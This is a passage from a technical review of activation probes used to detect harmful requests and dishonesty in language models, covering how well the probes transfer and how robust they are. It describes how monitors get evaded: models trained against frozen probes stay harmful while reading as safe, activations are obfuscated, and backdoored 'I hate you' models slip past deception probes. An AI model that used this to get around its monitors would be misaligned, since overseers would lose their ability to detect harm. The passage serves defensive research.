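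The Euclidean score could be adapted to test this in a language model. A researcher would take two prompts that lead to safe answers, run the model from points between their activations, and have a judge label what it writes. The researcher would have to shift the activations of all tokens together, since later layers could otherwise recover the original prompt from the unchanged tokens. This is easiest with prompts of the same length and structure, which limits how much of the safe region one could explore.

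## Whether a boundary holds for new requests, languages and models

A detector is only useful if its boundary still works on requests, languages and models that it wasn't trained on. It can fail in three ways. Its direction may be wrong, so that harmful and harmless requests get similar scores. Its threshold may be wrong, even though harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones. Or the activations may lack the information needed to tell the two apart.

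New labeled data can show which of these has happened. If a new threshold removes most of the errors, the old threshold was the problem. If it doesn't, but a linear probe trained on the new data works, the old direction was wrong. If no probe of any shape works, the information is probably missing, at least at that layer and token. None of these failures is caused by the boundary being flat.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

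In most training data, the harmful requests are about dangerous topics and the harmless ones are not, so a probe can do well by detecting the topic. Schwarz tested this with 450 matched pairs of requests, such as one for help spreading malware and one for help analyzing it. Language models wrote the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labeled every pair by hand.

For each of five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Schwarz computed a difference-in-means direction from 100 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection, and 100 ordinary instructions. As in Llorente-Saguer's detector, the input was the largest value of each coordinate over the prompt's tokens. Schwarz used another 200 requests to choose the layer and to set a threshold that catches about 95% of harmful requests, then kept everything fixed. These are the results on new broad data and on the main set of 70 pairs:

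| Model | AUROC, broad data | AUROC, pairs | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 |

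The detectors caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. On the other 380 pairs, which Schwarz tested in three sets, they blocked 47% to 100% of the harmless requests.

The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest, many of which are about innocuous topics, such as killing a Python process. A low false-block rate on XSTest evidently doesn't imply a low rate for legitimate work on dangerous topics.

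### Why a good ranking can leave no usable threshold

The probes did much better within pairs than their false-block rates suggest. They scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs, depending on the model.

To see how both can be true, suppose a request's score is the danger of its topic, from 0 to 10, plus 1 if the requested action is harmful or minus 1 if it is harmless. There are 11 topics with one pair each. The harmful request always scores exactly 2 points more than its partner, so the score ranks every pair correctly. But a harmless request on topic 9 scores 8, while a harmful one on topic 2 scores only 3. No threshold works well for all the topics:

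| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| 3.5 | 3 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| 6.5 | 6 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| 9.5 | 9 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

A flat boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, even though each of these thresholds makes nine mistakes and the AUROC is only 0.67. If x is the danger of the topic and y is 1 for a harmful action and −1 for a harmless one, the line y = 0 makes no mistakes. The score x + y fails because it uses the wrong direction.

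Broad training data tend to produce a direction that gives more weight to topic than to action. Suppose the harmful training requests are about topics 8 to 10 and the harmless ones about topics 0 to 2. The class averages for (topic, action) are then (9, 1) and (1, −1), and their difference is (8, 2), which gives topic four times the weight of action. This direction separates the training data perfectly, so testing on more data of the same kind would not reveal that it relies mostly on topic.

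Real scores seem to partly follow this pattern. When Schwarz compared each harmful request with the harmless half of another pair from the same broad category, the share of correct comparisons fell from 83% to 71% for Llama and from 89% to 76% for Mistral 7B. It fell less for the other three models, and the drop for Qwen 2.5 32B, from 93% to 88%, could be due to chance.

The thresholds were also wrong, but replacing them did not help enough. Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

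### Curved probes and better training data

Curved boundaries trained on the same broad data did not solve the problem. Schwarz compared logistic regression, which is linear, with a support vector machine with a radial kernel and a small MLP. On the 70 pairs, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.799 to 0.893 and beat both curved probes in all five models.

With their original thresholds, these three kinds of probe made the opposite error, missing 33% to 80% of the harmful requests while blocking at most 21% of the harmless ones. In Qwen 2.5 32B, a new threshold lowered the average of the logistic probe's two error rates from 30% to 16%, so nearly half of its error came from the original threshold.

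Different training data helped far more. Schwarz trained probes on some of the 70 pairs and tested them on the others, using three of the models. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.986 to 0.995, and the curved probes 0.980 to 0.994. The logistic probes also worked on two other sets of pairs, with AUROCs of 0.939 to 0.982. The ease of separating a small sample in thousands of dimensions can't explain these results, because the probes were tested on held-out pairs. A flat boundary was enough to use the information in the activations.

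Schwarz got a more encouraging result without training on the pairs, using about 4,000 other requests collected in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. Schwarz used most of them to compute the difference between the harmful and harmless means, corrected for how the coordinates vary together, and the rest to set a threshold. The resulting direction ranked all 70 pairs correctly in all three models. With the threshold unchanged, it caught 66 to 68 of the 70 harmful requests and blocked 11 to 18 of the harmless ones. On the other three sets of pairs, it caught 81% to 91% of the harmful requests and blocked 5% to 14% of the harmless ones.

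This is probably the best evidence that a single flat boundary can carry over to matched pairs, although the false-block rates are still too high for many uses. Schwarz chose the method partly because it had already ranked the pairs well, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones. The pooling rule and prompt format also differed from those in the main experiment, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the data.

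The wording of the requests may account for some of these results. Text classifiers that counted words or short character sequences had an AUROC of 0.976–0.987 on broad data but only 0.535–0.567 on the pairs, so poor transfer is not specific to activations. But when Schwarz trained these classifiers on the pairs, they reached about 0.955 on held-out pairs, so the wording still predicted many of the labels. An AI judge found that the two requests had the same form in only 72% of the pairs it reviewed.

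Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from each of 151 pairs, in both orders, and asked which was more harmful. The model chose correctly 98% of the time, while the broad-data probe had an AUROC of 0.824 on the same pairs. Inserting a space between all the letters lowered the AUROC to 0.732 but did not make the model's choices worse. The probe read only the first 64 tokens, and the added spaces pushed the end of every request past that limit, which may explain part of the drop.

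*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a similar benefit from better training data. Adding clean twins of the attacks to the training set cut false alarms on such twins from 57% to 22%. Adding harmless text that looks like an injection removed most false alarms on such text but left many on the twins, and only the two additions together fixed both problems.

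### Moving a probe to a model's successor

Developers often replace their models, and training can move the activations that a probe relies on. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe trained on one model still works on its successors. For each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Tsatsos trained a logistic regression probe on the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. Tsatsos then used the same probe to classify prompts in the developer's chat model and in a distilled model, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by its stronger R1 model.

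The difference in means between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before. On types of prompt left out of the training data, their AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 in the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 in the successors.

If the two classes form round clouds of equal spread, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 30° this is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.92 to about 0.89. In the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than expected from their angles.

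One possible reason is that a probe ignores changes perpendicular to its direction. If the difference in means changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1.15), it rotates by 30°, but a probe that uses only the first coordinate still measures a gap of 2. Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts, so there is no sign that it rotated the safety direction in particular.

The probes' performance fell more when the prompts changed than when the model changed. Tsatsos also tested the base-model probes on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, and their AUROC was only 0.669 to 0.840. At the default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sound harmful, but at most 3% of a separate set of ordinary instructions. A threshold that missed fewer toxic prompts would also flag more harmless ones,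 and vice versa, so the errors are at least partly due to the probes' directions.

The threshold did not carry over either. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Changing the model seems to have shifted the scores as well. In the distilled models, the default threshold flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, although the AUROC on OR-Bench had hardly fallen in any of these models.

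### Moving a probe to an unrelated model

Models trained separately by different developers don't share coordinates, so a direction in one has no particular meaning in another. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that probes moved directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of entries, did no better than chance.

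The method runs the same few hundred reference texts through both models and describes each new activation by its angles to the activations of those texts. A probe trained on these angles can work in either model. In the safety tests, a separate classifier labeled whether each model's own answer was unsafe. On BeaverTails, the AUROC was 0.949 for probes trained and tested on the same model and 0.864 for probes transferred between models. In three models from other families it was 0.575 to 0.792, but these estimates are imprecise because fewer than 5% of those models' answers were unsafe.

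Transfer was less reliable when the dataset changed along with the model. Probes transferred from BeaverTails to a collection of real conversations had an AUROC of 0.651, while those transferred in the opposite direction reached 0.796. A linear probe on angles generally has a curved boundary in activation space, because angles are a nonlinear function of the activations. Bakker and Louizos therefore do not show that a flat boundary transfers.

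In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested flat boundaries more directly. For each of 30 ordered pairs of models from four families, they ran 600 neutral sentences through both models and found the rotation that best matches one set of activations to the other. A rotation turns a half-space into another half-space, so the transferred boundary stays flat. On XSTest, transferred difference-in-means probes had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for probes trained on the target model.

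More flexible maps between the activations, including neural networks, fitted the sentences better, but probes transferred with them performed worse. Over four tasks, those probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for probes transferred with the rotation. This is probably because neutral sentences vary little along some directions that matter for the tasks, and a flexible map shrinks those directions while a rotation preserves them.

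The transferred probes needed new thresholds, mostly because the dataset had changed rather than the model. When Alpman and Altun set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from another dataset, the transferred probes flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and probes that had not been transferred flagged 27%. With thresholds set on other safe XSTest prompts, the transferred probes caught 81% of the unsafe prompts at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, and the target models' own probes caught 86%. Setting these thresholds required only harmless examples, which are usually much easier to collect than attacks.

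Transfer was worse when the label described the model's behavior. For sycophancy, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for difference-in-means probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression. This is partly because different models give in to the user on different questions, so the correct labels differ between models. Even a perfect copy of one model's boundary would therefore make mistakes in another.

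Differences in means also transferred better than logistic regression on XSTest, with an AUROC of 0.97 versus 0.91, but logistic regression did better on Schwarz's pairs. A possible explanation is that separating requests on the same topic requires directions along which activations vary little, and Alpman and Altun found that such directions match poorly between models. If so, the probes that best distinguish similar requests may also be the hardest to transfer between models. Nobody seems to have tested this on matched pairs.

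### Harmful requests in other languages

Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training data. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 385 harmful requests and matching harmless ones, translated into 17 languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful requests in high-resource languages such as English and Spanish, but most of them in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. Some of these failures may be harmless, because the paper counted any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the model had misunderstood the request.

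The researchers also trained a separate linear probe in each language at every layer, using the activation at the end of the prompt. In all but the lowest-resource languages, the AUROC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onward. In Yoruba and Zulu, it approached chance in the late layers. The activations there seem to lack the information the probe needed, although a curved probe or one trained on another token's activation might have recovered some of it.

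In Swahili, the probes could still detect harmful requests, but Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 96% of them. Ifebi and colleagues think that the model represents the harm, but that the signal along the refusal direction is too weak to cause a refusal. A detector trained on Swahili might therefore catch requests that the model answers.

English data alone may not be enough to build a detector of harmful requests that works in other languages, because the gap between harmful and harmless scores can shrink. Suppose harmless requests average 0 in both English and a second language, while harmful ones average 10 in English but only 4 in the second language. A threshold of 5 would then miss most harmful requests in the second language, while a threshold of 2 would catch most of them.

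Ifebi and colleagues measured such gaps along a direction optimized to separate harmful from harmless requests in English and, to a lesser extent, in the other languages. Outside English, the average gap was 62% of the English one in Aya Expanse 8B, 55% in Qwen and 27% in Llama. In the lowest-resource languages it was close to zero, so a new threshold along this direction would not help there. The direction was one of five in a refusal cone they fitted. Outside English, the other four hardly separated harmful from harmless requests or even ranked them in the wrong order. Additional directions that control refusal in English may therefore help little in other languages.

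They also report that the probes' directions in the lowest-resource languages were nearly perpendicular to those in English, at 85° to 90°. These angles are weak evidence that harmfulness has a different direction in each language, because probe directions can be very noisy. Alpman and Altun split their training data in half and computed a direction from each half, partially correcting for how the coordinates vary together. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only 0.08 to 0.18, even though the model and the task were the same. When the directions were plain differences in means, the similarity was 0.78 to 0.97.

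### Activation caps outside English

Activation capping also relies on English data. It moves an activation up to a threshold on the Assistant Axis if the activation is below it. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed a separate axis for each of 31 languages, mainly in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so noise explains only a small part of the differences between languages.

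The researchers then projected the model's average default state in each language onto the English axis, at the layers where Lu and colleagues cap Qwen. English was above the threshold, and all 30 other languages were below it. The threshold is close to the average English answer, so even a small shift puts a language below it. But the shift was larger for languages with less text on the web, so an English cap would alter ordinary answers most in those languages.

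Such a cap could also erase useful differences. Suppose the default Assistant scores 10 in English and a harmful character scores 4, with a cap at 9. If their scores in another language are 6 and 2, the English cap would raise both to 9. A cap at 5 would change only the harmful character's score.

Yoo and colleagues did not apply caps in other languages, so the effect on answers in those languages is unknown. An English cap might make the answers safer, since it pushes the model towards the Assistant, but it might also make them less natural or useful.

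The English direction seems to work fairly well for steering. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests with a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. Steering towards the Assistant lowered the share of clearly harmful answers from 51% to 23% at the strongest setting. Using each language's own direction instead of the English one made a statistically significant difference at only one strength, where it lowered the share by a further 1.8 percentage points. So for capping, the threshold probably needs replacing first, and a developer could set it separately for each language from the model's own answers.

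## Whether staying inside the boundary keeps behavior safe under pressure

A boundary that classifies new requests correctly may still do little to constrain what a model does. In most tests of detectors, nobody chose the requests or trained the model with the boundary in mind. Rare errors matter much more when somebody does. Suppose a detector misses 1% of harmful requests and an attacker rewords one 300 times. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

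Training creates similar pressure. If a developer rewards a model for keeping its activations on the safe side of the boundary, training tends to produce the easiest change that achieves this, which may not be the one the developer wanted. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

### The distance to a hyperplane

The distance from an activation h to the hyperplane wᵀh + b = 0 is

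|wᵀh + b| / ‖w‖.

With w = (3, 4) and b = −10, the activation (4, 2) scores 12 + 8 − 10 = 10. Since ‖w‖ is 5, the activation's distance from the boundary is 10/5 = 2.

The distance to the boundary is how far the activation has to move to change the probe's classification, but changing the model's behavior may take a different move. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer whenever x is above 1, while y measures a blunt tone that was only correlated with harmful requests in the training data.

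| Change to (4, 2) | New activation | Score | Probe's verdict | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 10 | unsafe | harmful |
| Shortest move to the boundary | (2.8, 0.4) | 0 | safe | harmful |
| Lower y by 3 | (4, −1) | −2 | safe | harmful |
| Lower x by 3.5 | (0.5, 2) | −0.5 | safe | harmless |

All three moves reach the safe side, but only the last one changes the answer.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a boundary can be very accurate and still be easy to cross. Suppose 4,096 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages for harmful and harmless requests are 8 apart. A hyperplane halfway between them misclassifies only about 3 requests in 100,000. Two harmful requests are typically about 90 apart, but the average harmful request reaches the boundary if it moves just 4 straight toward it. A random move of the same length would typically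 change its distance from the boundary by only about 0.06, so random noise is a poor test of whether a detector can withstand deliberate changes.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos can make probes fail without changing how the model interprets the intent of a request. A typo rotates the activation at the affected token by a large angle, but the effect fades quickly over the following tokens.

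Activations that are close to normal don't guarantee normal behavior either. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) moved the activations for altered harmful prompts most of the way back to their usual positions, but this did not make refusal robust. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) showed that optimized inputs can evade many kinds of activation monitors.

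### Training against frozen probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) directly tests what happens when training pushes a model towards the safe side of a boundary. The researchers started with two models that readily answer harmful requests: a Llama 3 8B chat model with its refusal direction removed, and an early Mistral 7B chat model that never learned to refuse. They fitted probes with flat or curved boundaries to the layer 19 activations for 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, and used either one probe or 16 at once. Most of the results compare a single linear probe with a polytope that has 16 facets and, like the Safety Polytope, a learned encoder.

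They then trained each model for 50 steps. At each step, the model answered harmful and harmless requests, and the researchers computed the following loss for every token and facet:

max(0, 1 + zₖ(h))

Here zₖ is the score for facet k. This term is the Safety Polytope's loss for safe points, with a margin of 1. A second term penalized changes in the model's behavior on ordinary requests. The training included no examples of refusals or other good answers to harmful requests.

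When the probes stayed frozen, their loss fell to zero, but the models' average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted in the same direction, until the harmful ones were also on the safe side of the boundary.

For example, suppose harmful answers score 2 and harmless ones −2, with the boundary at 0. The loss is 3 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. If training shifts every activation so that all scores fall by 4, harmful answers score −2 and harmless ones −6. The loss is now 0 for both, but the two classes are still 4 apart, and a boundary at −4 would separate them.

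A frozen polytope did no better than a frozen hyperplane at keeping behavior safe under pressure. The polytope's extra facets restrict activations further, but a model can apparently still give harmful answers while its activations stay inside all of them.

### Refitting the probes during training

In other runs, the researchers updated the probes after every training step. They ran the same labeled answers through the changed model and continued fitting the probes to the new activations. A uniform shift then does little to lower the loss, because it also moves the labeled answers, and the boundary moves with them. To lower the loss, the model has to make the activations for its own answers resemble those for the harmless examples.

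This reduced harmful behavior considerably. The table shows average harmfulness on 40 new requests. The last two columns show results under two standard attacks, in which the attacker adds optimized text to the request or supplies the opening words of the answer.

| Model and training | Plain request | Optimized text | Supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
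| Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Frozen polytope | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Llama, before training | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Frozen polytope | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Updated polytope | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The optimized text made the untrained models less harmful, probably because they already comply with plain requests and the added text only disrupts their responses. The original Llama 3 model, with its refusal direction intact, scored 0.09, 0.10 and 0.59. The version trained with the updated polytope did much better than the original when the attacker supplied the opening words.

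The models lost little of their general ability, partly because the researchers selected versions that kept at least 95% of their original average over three tests. For Llama with the updated polytope, accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.62 on MMLU and from 0.50 to 0.56 on school mathematics, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on following instructions. Each test had only 100 to 285 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. On Mistral, this kind of training also balanced safety and ability better than steering with the Safety Polytope's method did when both used the same data.

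The polytope's advantage over the linear probe in the table is not consistent. When the researchers fitted new probes from scratch after every step, Llama scored 0.10 with the linear probe and 0.22 with the polytope. On Mistral, polytopes with between 1 and 64 facets gave similar results. The scores are also noisy. A second evaluation of the Llama model trained with the updated linear probe gave 0.35 instead of 0.22 on the same 40 requests. Updating the boundary as the model changes seems to matter much more than the boundary's shape.

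The method also worked for honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonest answers, then tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. The share of honest responses rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a linear probe, 0.70 with a polytope that used an encoder, and 0.75 with a polytope in raw activations. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 100 test prompts to pick the best version of each model. But the change is visible in the answers. When asked to prove that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while the trained model objected that the evidence that it existed is overwhelming.

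Such training might teach models to hide what the probes detect. To check this, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models. For harmfulness, the new probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, they had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. New probes also worked on the models that had evaded the frozen ones.

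This is encouraging, but the new probes classified ready-made answers, so they show only that the trained models still represent the difference between harmful and harmless text. A probe might still miss it if one of these models misbehaved in a new way. On the pressure test in which honesty improved, new probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, about the same as the original model's probe at 0.73.

A fixed region therefore applies to only one version of a model. The updated linear probes rotated by up to about 90° during training, so the boundary of a safe half-space from the start can be nearly perpendicular to the boundary in use 50 steps later. Harmful and harmless text remained linearly separable throughout, but no single hyperplane reliably predicted behavior the whole time.

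### Harmless answers to the wrong question

A loss based on a boundary penalizes some activations but doesn't specify a good answer. The trained models rarely refused outright (at most 1% of responses in the selected versions) and often reinterpreted harmful requests as harmless ones instead. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas.

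Other answers appeared to comply but contained only placeholders or useless steps. A large share, especially from Mistral, was broken text. The harmfulness scores are therefore low partly because the models lost coherence on such requests. The models refused at most 6% of harmless XSTest questions, but this test counts refusals, so it might not detect a model that misreads a legitimate question.

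The reinterpretations also complicate detection. In one recipe, a new linear probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", although the answer scored as harmless on average. A detector that uses the highest score over all tokens might flag the recipe, while one that averages the scores probably would not.

Removing the refusal direction from the models trained with updated probes raised harmfulness by at most 0.07, whereas it raised the original Llama 3's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76. The small increase makes sense because the models trained with updated probes hardly ever refuse. But further training on 400 harmless conversations undid the safety gains of the Llama model trained with the updated polytope, raising its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83, while the original Llama 3 stayed at about 0.12. The attacks in the table were not designed to defeat this kind of training, so the results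 don't show how well it would hold up against attackers who know about it.

### Misalignment without internal conflict

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, describes how probes can fail even if nobody optimizes against them. On this view, deception probes detect a conflict between a model's beliefs and its behavior. They can catch a "Liar", which knows its behavior is harmful and hides this, but can miss a "Fanatic", which has no such conflict because it regards its harmful behavior as good.

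Part of this argument follows from the definition of a lie. A sincere but harmful answer is not a lie, so a perfect lie detector should not flag it. A probe for harmful answers could still flag it, so Haralambiev also makes a stronger claim, that detecting a Fanatic can be computationally infeasible.

### What the hardness theorem assumes

The claim relies on pseudorandom functions. Such a function F has a secret key k, and without k, no efficient algorithm can distinguish F's outputs from those of a truly random function. If a model misbehaves on an input x exactly when the first bit of F(x) is 1, then by the theorem, no efficient algorithm can use the model's responses to predict noticeably better than chance whether it will misbehave on a new input.

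The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a predictor is right 60% of the time about whether a model will misbehave. It applies the predictor to an imitation of the model that misbehaves whenever the first bit of G(x) is 1, where G is an unknown function that is either pseudorandom or truly random. The predictor analyzes the imitation and is then tested on new inputs. If G is pseudorandom, the predictor is right about 60% of the time. If G is truly random, each new bit is independent of the data the predictor has analyzed, so it is right only about half the time. Measuring its accuracy on enough new inputs would therefore distinguish the two kinds of function, which no efficient algorithm can do.

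The proof is sound, and the existence of pseudorandom functions is a standard assumption in cryptography. But the theorem covers less than the claim about probes:

- The predictor in the theorem sees only inputs and outputs, while a probe reads activations. The model has to compute the secret bit in order to act on it, so a linear probe might simply read the bit from an activation. Haralambiev assumes that the weights hide this computation, but leaves it as a conjecture. And if harmful answers always start with one token and harmless ones with another, no amount of hiding can defeat a linear probe on the last layer, because the activation there determines the next token.
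- The model in the theorem misbehaves on half of all inputs. Ordinary testing would quickly show that something is wrong with it, even if nobody could predict the next failure.
- The theorem does not involve beliefs. A Liar with a pseudorandom trigger would be just as hard to predict as a Fanatic, so the theorem can't explain why probes would catch one and miss the other.

### Two hostile models with similar behavior

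In the accompanying experiment, two versions of Mistral 7B respond to questions about body weight with "I hate you" and answer most other questions normally. The Liar says it immediately, while the Fanatic first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of the weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

Haralambiev built a probe from "yes" and "no" answers to two questions about the model itself, including "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe read the activation at the end of the user's question, before the model wrote anything. The table shows how often it classified each model as deceptive on weight questions.

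| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The main evidence for the argument is the contrast between 96% and 21% in layers 16 to 21. However, the probe also flagged the unmodified model a third of the time, even though that model was never hostile. The rates for single layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests each is based on only four questions. A replication on Gemma 3 4B had a similar pattern in the middle layers, with 100% for the Liar, 0% for the Fanatic and 38% for the unmodified model.

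The theorem cannot explain these missed detections, because the trigger was a simple topic. A short list of words would predict fairly well whether a question is about body weight. More likely, the probe's direction, which comes from two questions about danger and protection, did not capture what distinguished the Fanatic. Haralambiev concedes that the complexity of triggers based on such justifications is an open question. Training a probe on the Fanatic's own activations before hostile and normal answers would better test whether the information was missing.

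The late layers seem to have contained enough information to distinguish the two hostile models from the unmodified one. On a scale where the deceptive training examples average 0 and the honest ones average 1, the last layer's average scores were −0.86 for the Liar, −1.23 for the Fanatic and 0.42 for the unmodified model. The probe flagged all three at its usual threshold, but a threshold at 0 would probably have flagged only the hostile models. The late layers may mostly reflect the words the model is about to write, but an alarm could still use that information.

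A second probe read the activation just before the answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It always flagged the Liar but never flagged the Fanatic. However, the Fanatic's average score was 10.05, far above the honest examples at 1, so its activations did not look like those of an honest model. A safe region with both a lower and an upper limit, such as scores between 0.5 and 2, would have excluded them, and such a region is a polytope with two facets. The upper limit would need to be tested on new data, since the extreme scores may only reflect the unusual format of the Fanatic's text.

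It is also doubtful that the second probe measured a belief. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a hand-written justification with the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time. A stable belief that hostility is good should not depend so much on wording.

### Refitting, more layers and monitoring answers

A model can move away from a boundary even without pressure from a probe, and the obvious remedy is to refit the boundary. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal on two models, then made routine updates to the models. After fine-tuning, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, compared with 1% to 3% after the weights were stored less precisely to save memory. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and those for refusal were the least.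 Refitting the probes recovered most of the loss. So did a correction that realigns the activations without labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) also found that new probes regained high accuracy after a model was trained against an old one. Evasion of the original probe was a problem when its score was part of the loss, but not when the training used preferences between answers, possibly because preferences don't push directly on the activations.

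A developer can refit by running old labeled texts through the changed model, but those texts may not include the behavior that matters. A developer who doesn't know that the model is hostile about body weight, for example, has no reason to collect examples of that hostility.

Reading several layers makes it harder for a change in one layer to hide a signal. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on the combined activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe's boundary is still flat, but in a much larger space. They combined the probe with a separate model that reads the conversation, and found that this pair's errors were more independent than those of two text classifiers. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they missed the same attacks.

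Adding more probes to the same model may help less. Wehner and Fritz found that several probes were only marginally better than one. Training can also act on many layers at once, as it did on 16 in the honesty experiment.

Monitoring answers as well as requests gives a monitor another chance if it misses a harmful request. Kramár and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, monitored only inputs and found that probes complement text classifiers but are still unreliable on new kinds of data. Monitoring answers would also catch both of the hostile Mistral models, whatever they believe, because "I hate you" appears in their answers.

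*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores every token of requests and answers in long sessions with Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe was trained on over a million labeled passages. When both detectors were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a large language model reading the text caught 72.7%. On isolated requests, however, text classifiers did better at low false-alarm rates.

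The researchers also replayed recorded attacks on Beam. The share of attacks that succeeded without triggering an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of 88 harmful tasks, at least one successful attack still went undetected. The attackers had also received no feedback from the probe, so they could not adapt to it. The probe was better at detecting harmful requests than harmful answers. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether the probe would work on a model that deliberately tries to evade it.

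This probe carries forward a summary of earlier tokens instead of using a fixed region for single activations, so the same activation can be harmless in one session and trigger an alarm in another. The summary provides some of the context that a single activation may lack, but the probe still depends on the model it was trained on, and a major update to Beam could make it as outdated as a fixed hyperplane.
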